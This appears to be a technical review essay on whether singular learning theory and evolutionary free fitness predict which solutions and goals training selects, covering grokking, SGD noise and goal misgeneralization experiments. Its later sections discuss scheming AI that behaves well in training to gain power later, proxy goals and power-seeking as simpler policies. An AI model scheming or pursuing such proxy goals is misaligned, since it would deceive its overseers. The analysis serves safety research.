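In the transformers, memorization replaced a general solution. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with a network fitting its training examples early but generalizing only much later, and suddenly. Cullen and colleagues studied it in two-layer networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units from 100 random starting points. After the networks had fitted the training examples, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on new examples increased sharply.

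The estimate tracked performance on new examples even though it used only training examples. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the networks moved from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior would favor the generalizing one from the start, so the theory offers a reason why the networks end up there but not why they take so long.

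Their exact formulas can't be used to compare memorizing and generalizing solutions, so the evidence that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC comes from the estimated LLC curves. For this network, the formulas give an LLC of about 2,800 to 27,100 for a memorizing solution and 80,896 for a typical generalizing one, which is the opposite order. But the formula for memorization holds the hidden weights fixed and counts only the output weights.

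Curvature also peaked before the networks generalized and then fell, so the LLC added little to curvature for detecting the transition. The two measures diverged only afterward, when the LLC kept falling but curvature rose.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could predict the delay. The hypothesis related the time to grok to the change in free energy between the two solutions, by analogy with chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Of 500 networks trained on the same kind of addition, 168 grokked, and the relation was weak but in the expected direction. A second test, on 60 toy autoencoders, was inconclusive because the direction of the relation depended on how Lakkapragada identified the jumps.

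A weak relation is not surprising. The rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference between their energies. Likewise, how long a population takes to cross a fitness valley depends on the harmful mutations along the way. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

### Comparing many runs with the posterior

A more direct test is to train many networks on the same data and compare how often they reach each solution with its posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues did this for several standard networks and data sets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For each function that makes no errors on the training set, they estimated how often SGD arrives at it and its Bayesian probability given zero training error.

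The two probabilities correlated closely. A tiny fraction of all possible functions had most of the probability under both methods. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like Bayesian sampling, and is not the main reason these networks tend to learn simple functions. They treat the differences between optimizers as second-order effects.

This is the strongest evidence that solution volume affects what training finds. Every function compared makes zero errors on the training set, so none has an advantage in accuracy. This is like comparing phenotypes that have equal fitness but different numbers of genotypes. The comparison does not test whether more accurate solutions replace simpler, less accurate ones at the predicted sample size, or whether the odds grow with n at the rate set by λ.

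Wang and Murfet tried to change the outcome by changing the LLC. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested strings of parentheses. The training data left out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Only a network that checks the nesting rejects the omitted strings, so testing on them shows which rule it learned.

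Networks trained on the original data classified an average of 31% of the omitted strings correctly. Most had learned the counting rule. Wang and Murfet then added strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them raised the estimated LLC of the nesting rule and barely changed that of the counting rule. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned the counting rule, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%.

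Another set of strings, designed to raise the LLC of the counting rule, instead lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for the nesting rule. The average accuracy of 100 new networks still changed in the direction that the measured LLCs implied, rising to 49.7%.

These results support the direction of the Bayesian preference better than its size. If about 31% of the original networks had learned the nesting rule, the odds would be roughly 2 to 1. With 10,000 examples, the free energy formula gives those odds only if the two LLCs differ by less than 0.1. If they differed by 1, nearly all the networks should have learned the same rule, unless the constant terms canceled the difference. The added strings also changed the slopes that SGD followed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of volume.

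### Noise and temperature

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) showed that SGD would sample from a Boltzmann distribution if the noise in the gradient were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) examined SGD with a constant learning rate (step size), which moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei adjusted the settings to make these fluctuations resemble the posterior. Since their analysis centers on one optimum, it does not determine how often training reaches one optimum instead of another.

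In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) found that the noise in real networks is far from uniform and can be confined to as few as 1% of the possible directions. They proved that SGD minimizes the average of some potential together with an entropy term, but this potential is generally not the training loss. The most likely paths do not settle into random motion around a minimum and can loop.

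Uneven noise can make SGD favor one valley over another with the same loss and shape. Suppose two such valleys are separated by a barrier of height 10, and the noise strength, which plays the role of temperature, is 1 in valley A and 2 in valley B. If the noise were equal, the valleys would be equally probable. In the standard continuous-time model of SGD, A is instead about 210 times as probable as B, because the stronger noise makes B much easier to leave. These odds depend on the height of the barrier, which does not appear in the free energy formula.

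Evolution has a similar problem when mutation is irreversible, because log fitness is then no longer the quantity that combines with entropy in Iwasa's theorem. In Chaudhari and Soatto's result, the potential is likewise no longer the training loss. In both fields, a system can minimize some free energy without following the trade-off in the simple formula.

Recent work tries to identify cases in which the potential is the training loss after all. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes U − TS, where U is the expected training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) proves a version of this for networks whose output does not change when all the weights grow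 by the same factor. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the temperature is

T = η_eff σ²/2

where η_eff is the effective learning rate and σ² measures the noise in the gradient. The theorem rests on several assumptions, and a single number for the noise leaves out the unevenness that Chaudhari and Soatto found.

If this description is accurate, 1/T takes the place of n, the number of examples. Doubling the learning rate would affect the trade-off like halving n, and gradually lowering the learning rate during training would act like collecting more data. Volume should then matter more at high learning rates and with small batches, which make the gradient noisier.

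Experiments by Lau and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained ResNet18, an image-classification network, and varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The same results count against taking the posterior as a literal description of training, because the posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior but not on the learning rate or batch size.

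### Saddles in deep linear networks

The plateaus in the loss raise another difficulty, because training often slows down near a saddle, a point where the loss is level but falls in some directions. Deep linear networks show this clearly, since mathematicians can solve their training exactly. Levine describes a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli in which, for suitable starting weights, the network learns several independent patterns, or modes. In a network with two matrices, the learned strength a of a mode approaches its target s according to

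τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Suppose one mode has a target of 1 and another a target of 0.5, and both start at 0.001. With τ = 1, the stronger mode is half learned at time 3.5 and the weaker one at time 6.2. The loss drops when the network learns each mode and changes little in between.

This order depends only on the targets and the starting weights, whereas the posterior does not depend on the starting weights. If the weaker mode starts at 0.1 and the stronger one at 0.00001, the network learns the weaker mode first, with the weaker mode half learned at time 1.4 and the stronger one at time 5.8.

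Lee and colleagues used the Bayesian picture to predict that, in a network of this kind, the effect of one training example on another would peak or change sign when the network moved to a new stage. The network learned to tell animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. The example "dog" at first helped it learn about "sparrow", since both are animals, and later interfered, since only one is a bird. Retraining the network with individual examples left out confirmed the pattern. However, Lee and colleagues could also derive this pattern directly from the equations for the modes, so the result does not show that training follows the posterior.

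Levine posed the general question in September 2026 as an open problem called "Opposing staircases". The LLC is defined only at a minimum, so a solution first requires a version that works at saddles. The remaining steps are to calculate this version for each plateau of a deep linear network and to prove or disprove that it rises every time the loss falls.

The smallest deep linear network shows why the usual definition fails at a saddle. Its output is abx, the target is x, and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle with a loss of 1/2. In half of the area around it, a and b have the same sign and the loss is lower. The volume of nearby settings with a loss below 1/2 + ε therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent that the definition relies on does not exist.

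Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For this network, these are roughly the settings with |ab| < ε. Their volume is proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor, so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = 1, the ordinary LLC is 1/2. In this network, the proposed quantity therefore falls rather than rises as the loss falls.

It also has a more general limitation, which is that the exponent at any saddle is at most 1, however large the network is. The loss near a saddle is higher in some places and lower in others, so it equals the saddle's loss along a whole surface between them, and the volume close to that surface keeps the exponent from exceeding 1. The LLC at a minimum of the loss can be much higher. For example, it is 950 for two matrices whose product is a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10, with 10 hidden units. A rising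 staircase of complexity would therefore need a different definition.

This affects how to interpret LLC curves recorded during training. The estimator of Lau and colleagues gives a number at any point, even a saddle. But if the samples move downhill, their average loss can fall below the loss at the starting point, which makes the estimate negative. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates for some highly degenerate solutions unless they tuned the sampler further. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by pulling the samples strongly toward the current parameters, but this makes the estimates depend more on the strength of the pull.

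Local sampling can still predict how a network responds to its training data. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells connect the bottom to the top. Samples around networks at different points in training indicated that grids with fewer occupied cells would make the task easier to learn. New networks trained on more of these grids did learn faster. This is evidence that the volume around a network contains useful information about its next steps, but the experiment did not test which of several distant solutions training would reach.

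## What the two theories say about which goals are selected

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each possible observation. One can treat a goal as a class of policies that behave alike. For example, policies that head for a coin wherever it lies form one class, and policies that always move right form another. In both theories, the weight of a class depends on how well its policies perform and how many underlying states it contains. Neither theory includes the concept of a goal, so everything they imply about goals comes from these two quantities.

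The free fitness literature contains no claims about learned goals, so applying free fitness to them is an inference from the formula. Singular learning theory is more directly connected to learned goals, because researchers have extended it to reinforcement learning and used it to discuss goal misgeneralization.

### Regret in place of loss

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with the regret, G, because reinforcement learning provides rewards instead of correct answers. The regret is the best expected return an agent could achieve minus the expected return of its policy. The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted. They borrow a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^(−cost), so a parameter setting w has posterior weight ρ(w) e^(−nG_n(w)),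 where n is the number of episodes and G_n is the regret estimated from them.

The policy that produces the episodes changes during training, so the estimate has to correct for the difference between policies. To evaluate one policy using episodes from another, Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by its probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the second. An episode that is twice as likely under the first policy counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so only the probabilities of the agent's actions matter.

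They prove that the free energy of a small region around a solution w₀ is

F_n = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms

Which of two solutions is favored therefore switches at a critical number of episodes, n*. The equation for n* is the same as in supervised learning, except that the difference in regret, δG, replaces the difference in loss.

The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting point. This rules out many games of chance, because a winning lottery ticket pays more than any policy earns on average. The requirement holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. A proxy goal that sometimes fails in training is only a locally optimal solution. For such solutions, a version of Watanabe's variance condition must also hold, and one has to check it case by case.

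Another problem is that n* depends on the unit of reward, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the regret by 100, which makes n* much smaller. Log fitness cannot be rescaled arbitrarily, because reproductive success has a natural unit and population size determines ν.

### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a grid of 11 × 11 open cells, where a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks with every step, so shorter paths earn more. In a chosen share of episodes the cheese lies in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can lie anywhere. They trained a convolutional network with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them.

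The networks kept one policy for a long time and then changed quickly to another. At each change, the estimated LLC rose sharply and the regret fell. The table gives the mean estimates from 25 networks for which the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of episodes.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
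| 2 | Go to the top-left corner, by way of the cheese if it lies in that direction | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

In phase 2 the mouse navigates competently toward the wrong place. It never moves down or right, so it misses the cheese in roughly four episodes out of ten. In the run that Elliott and colleagues plot in detail, stopping training after 2,000 updates would have produced such an agent, even though going to the cheese already earned more reward.

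As the theory predicts, simple policies with high regret came before complex policies with low regret. But the timing does not match the theory if n is the number of training episodes. The phase 2 policy has a regret of about 0.37, calculated by counting the positions it misses. With this regret and the difference of 203 in the estimated LLC, the formula puts the switch to phase 3 at about 4,600 episodes. A single update used at least 9,600 episodes, so by update 2,000 the network had trained on more than 19 million and was still in phase 2. Reducing the mouse's reward for the cheese from 1 to 0.0002 would raise the calculated switch point to about 48 million episodes. Yet it would hardly affect training, because the optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradient. Elliott and colleagues claim only a qualitative match and leave open how the posterior relates to gradient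 descent.

Elliott and colleagues also varied the discount rate and the share of episodes with the cheese in the corner. The networks reached phase 2 sooner when later rewards were discounted more heavily. By their fitted formula, this took about 740 updates at a discount factor of 0.97 and 990 at 0.98. Heavier discounting increases the reward lost by wandering and so increases δG, which should make the switch happen earlier. It also gives gradient descent a stronger signal, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations. In some settings the networks skipped phase 2. They chose the setting in the table because it produced two transitions most often.

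The LLC estimates have two weaknesses. The theorem requires policies that depend analytically on the parameters, but the network used ReLU units. Elliott and colleagues also had to pull the samples strongly toward the trained parameters, partly to keep the sampler from finding better policies than the one under study. If better policies lie that close to the trained parameters, some of the plateaus may be saddles, where the usual LLC is undefined.

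During phase 3, when the network had already learned a goal, the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run while the policy stayed nearly the same. The network apparently kept moving toward simpler ways of implementing the same behavior. This resembles a population's movement along a neutral network.

### A proxy that rarely fails

Suppose a proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal except in 0.1% of episodes, where it loses a reward of 1. The difference in regret is 0.001. Suppose also that the intended goal has an LLC higher by 5. Without the smaller terms, the log odds in favor of the proxy are

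5 log n − 0.001n

The log odds in favor of the proxy peak at 37.6 when n = 5,000 episodes. They fall to zero at about 54,500 episodes and reach −42.4 at 100,000, where the posterior assigns almost no probability to the proxy.

In an evolutionary version, the proxy has a thousand times as many genotypes as the intended behavior, but its log fitness is lower by 0.001. The two are equally probable at ν = ln 1,000/0.001, or about 6,900, which corresponds to a haploid Wright–Fisher population of about 3,450. Smaller populations mostly have the proxy, and larger ones mostly have the intended behavior. This assumes that the situations in which the two differ recur often enough for selection to act on average fitness. If the environment stays constant for a very long time and then changes once, the fitness difference appears too late to affect which behavior the population has at that moment.

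The next table varies how often the proxy fails. The last column uses a gap in log fitness equal to the share of failures.

| Share of episodes in which the proxy fails | Critical number of episodes, n* | Failures by then | Critical ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,170 | 42 | 691 |
| 0.1% | 54,500 | 55 | 6,908 |
| 0.01% | 671,000 | 67 | 69,078 |

In the Bayesian case, the posterior shifts away from the proxy after about 40 to 70 failures, however rare they are. This number rises slowly as failures become rarer, whereas in the evolutionary case ν multiplied by the fitness gap is 6.9 in every row. Chance also matters more in the Bayesian case. With an average of 55 failures, the actual number typically varies by about 7, which moves the switch about 8,000 episodes earlier or later.

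The useful quantity for a designer is therefore the number of training episodes in which the two goals earn different rewards. A small share of episodes can suffice if training is long. The coin experiment supports this, at least qualitatively. In a comment below Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reader recalls that placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of training episodes corrected the behavior. But the mouse needed far more episodes than the formula gives, so a designer could not use the table to decide when to stop training.

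### Goals that earn exactly the same reward

If the proxy never fails in training, neither more data nor a larger population can expose it. In the evolutionary version, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the proxy for every value of ν. A large collection of independent populations would settle into a fixed mixture, with about one in a thousand showing the intended behavior.

Belrose and Pope discuss a similar problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. In a frog's natural surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot make a frog aim at one rather than the other. Free fitness gives a partial answer. If the two kinds of frog would behave differently somewhere else, they are two phenotypes of equal fitness, and their long-run odds are the ratio of their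 genotype counts. If they would behave identically everywhere, they are one phenotype, and the formula cannot give separate odds for each kind.

In the Bayesian version, when the proxy and the intended goal have equal regret, the odds in favor of the proxy grow roughly as n^δλ. If δλ is still 5, a tenfold increase in data multiplies those odds by about 100,000, even though no episode counts against the intended goal.

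But δλ can change when the failures disappear, because the LLC depends on the rewards in training. If the two goals always lead to the same actions in training, the LLC measures only how precisely the parameters must be set to produce those actions, not how precisely they must be set to behave well elsewhere. Suppose a single parameter between 0 and 1 decides what the agent does when the coin is not at the right-hand end, with values below 0.9 sending it right and the rest sending it to the coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, every value of this parameter earns the same reward. Both goals then have the same LLC, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many episodes there are, which matches the fixed mixture in the evolutionary case.

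The same caution applies to the mouse. Elliott and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues in which the cheese was always in the corner during training. The agents learned to seek the corner and kept seeking it when the cheese was elsewhere. Both theories allow this result, since corner-seeking earned full reward. But the LLC estimates of 126 and 329 come from networks that were also trained with the cheese in other places, so they do not measure how much simpler corner-seeking is when the cheese never moves.

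### The dispute over counting arguments

Goals that earn the same reward are also central to a dispute about deceptive AI. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. A very wide range of long-term goals could lead a capable model to do this if it understands that it is in training, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of this argument, in which the many routes to scheming are only grounds for giving the possibility substantial weight unless there is a reason to dismiss it.

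Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers can learn to add. Yet the examples leave open the answers to the rest of the 100 million possible pairs, and nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong on almost all of those pairs. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes, and they see no reason to trust it for goals when it fails for functions. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

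This reply works against an argument that counts functions. The Bayesian theory instead weights each function by the volume of parameters that compute it, and these volumes can differ enormously. Another comment below the essay similarly argues that simpler functions have more parameter settings, so counting settings does not predict that networks will fail to generalize. The addition example therefore does not settle whether schemers occupy more volume than other models.

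Volume also shows how much a large number of goals could matter. Suppose M different scheming goals and one intended goal all earn full reward. If each scheming goal has the LLC λ_s and the intended one has λ_i, the log odds in favor of scheming are about

log M + (λ_i − λ_s) log n

apart from constant terms. With a million examples, having a million scheming goals adds 13.8, which is exactly what a difference of 1 in the LLC adds. The number of goals does count, but a modest difference in complexity can cancel it or make it irrelevant. In the evolutionary version only the first kind of advantage exists, since the genotypes of all the scheming goals simply add up.

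Supporters of the counting argument can also claim that the variety of goals a schemer could have lowers its LLC. One comment below the essay describes a program that reads its goal from random bits in memory. If almost any goal would lead the program to behave well in training, the bits can take almost any value. A network might likewise store its goal in 20 parameters. A helpful network needs the right values for these parameters, which add 10 to its LLC in the ordinary bowl-shaped case. In a schemer, they could take almost any value and would add nothing to the LLC.

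Belrose and Pope dispute the picture behind this claim. They regard a goal as a description of patterns in behavior, not as a separate component that one could replace without changing the rest of the network. They argue that such a separation is inefficient, because the network would have to keep abilities that are useful only for other goals. They also expect training to disfavor scheming, because it seems to require long chains of reasoning and abrupt changes of behavior in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend toward functions that change gradually. These are reasons to expect a schemer to need more precisely set parameters, and so to occupy less volume. If a schemer needed another 20 ordinary parameters to work out what training rewards, they would cancel the advantage of 10.

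Neither side estimates these LLCs, so volume does not settle the dispute. But using volume replaces the principle of indifference with a definite measure, the prior over parameters, so experiments could address the question. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states that counting arguments in their general form hold only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A measured difference in the LLC would either provide such a reason or strengthen the original argument, depending on its sign.

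Any answer based on volume also assumes that the path training takes has little effect on where it ends. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats this as uncertain and analyzes separately the cases where the path matters a great deal and where it matters little. Carlsmith's report considers a path on which training first produces some ambitious long-term goal, which then gives the model a reason to scheme. Comparing final volumes would miss such a path, just as the stationary distribution does not show how long a population stays at a local optimum.

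### Simpler goals and intended goals

Training may not produce the best behavior even when the data point to only one. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one with a lower loss. By the formula for n*, the posterior can put more probability on the simple solution until there are enough data. They imagine developers who describe the desired behavior in a constitution and thousands of pages of further rules. A network that learns a shortcut and complies in most cases may need far fewer effective parameters than one that follows every exception.

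Elliott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety guarantees, which often assume that training comes close to an optimal policy. Suppose every policy within 0.001 of the lowest possible regret is safe. After a million episodes, the formula still allows an unsafe policy to be preferred if its LLC is more than about 72 below that of the optimal policy. The estimated LLC difference between the second and third phases of the mouse's policy was 203, so such a gap is not implausible even for a small task. However, the mouse's slow progress shows that the formula's numbers do not transfer directly to gradient descent.

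Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a trained network, for instance to run it on a phone, tends to trade some performance for lower complexity. This could make the problem worse. In the rounding experiments on Pythia models, networks with a higher LLC needed more precise parameters, so if the intended behavior depends on fine distinctions, coarse rounding might damage it before it damages the shortcut.

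Elliott and colleagues suggest two further applications. Reward models, which learn from human judgments and then score another model's answers, may learn to favor longer answers because that rule is simpler than one that tracks real quality. Further training against the same reward model would not correct this, because the error is in the reward itself. They also suggest that gaining resources or control could be a simpler policy than a separate strategy for each of many environments. They did not measure the LLC in either case, so both claims about which solution is simpler remain conjectures.

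Simplicity can also favor the intended solution, as it apparently did in the modular addition experiments. But as Levine states, nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution carries out the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that matches it in training. The LLC is a property of the model, the data and the loss, so the designer's intention can affect it only through them.

### The coin-seeking agent as an open problem

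In September 2026 Levine turned the coin example into a mathematical problem. The game is one-dimensional, and a two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play. The coin is placed at random in a fraction ε of training episodes and at the right-hand end in the rest. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right in a test where the coin is to the left. The answer should depend on ε, the number of hidden units and how the input represents the coin's position.

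For linear policies the answer is known: the representation of the input decides, and the starting weights do not. A small example shows why. Let the policy have two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and let it move right if the total is positive. The first input is always 1. The second is s if the coin lies to the right and −s if it lies to the left. If ε is zero, the coin is always to the right, so every training input is (1, s). Gradient descent then increases the two weights in the proportion 1 to s without limit. When the coin lies to the left, this increase changes the total in proportion to

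1 − s²

If s is 0.5, the total eventually becomes positive and the agent moves right, away from the coin. If s is 2, the total eventually becomes negative and the agent goes to the coin. The starting weights add only a fixed amount, which the growing term eventually exceeds unless s is exactly 1. The training episodes are the same in both cases, and only the scale of one input differs.

Volume favors the same goal as gradient descent here, but less strongly. Suppose the two weights are drawn at random, with every direction equally likely, and only the pairs that move right in training are kept. With s = 0.5, about 70% of these pairs also move right when the coin is to the left, whereas all networks do after enough gradient descent. With s = 2, about 30% do, compared with none after enough gradient descent.

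If ε is above zero, some training episodes place the coin to the left, and the linear policy eventually learns to go there. Levine notes that standard theories of infinitely wide networks agree with the linear result under certain conditions. For finite-width networks, the problem is open for every value of ε, including zero, even with only two hidden units.
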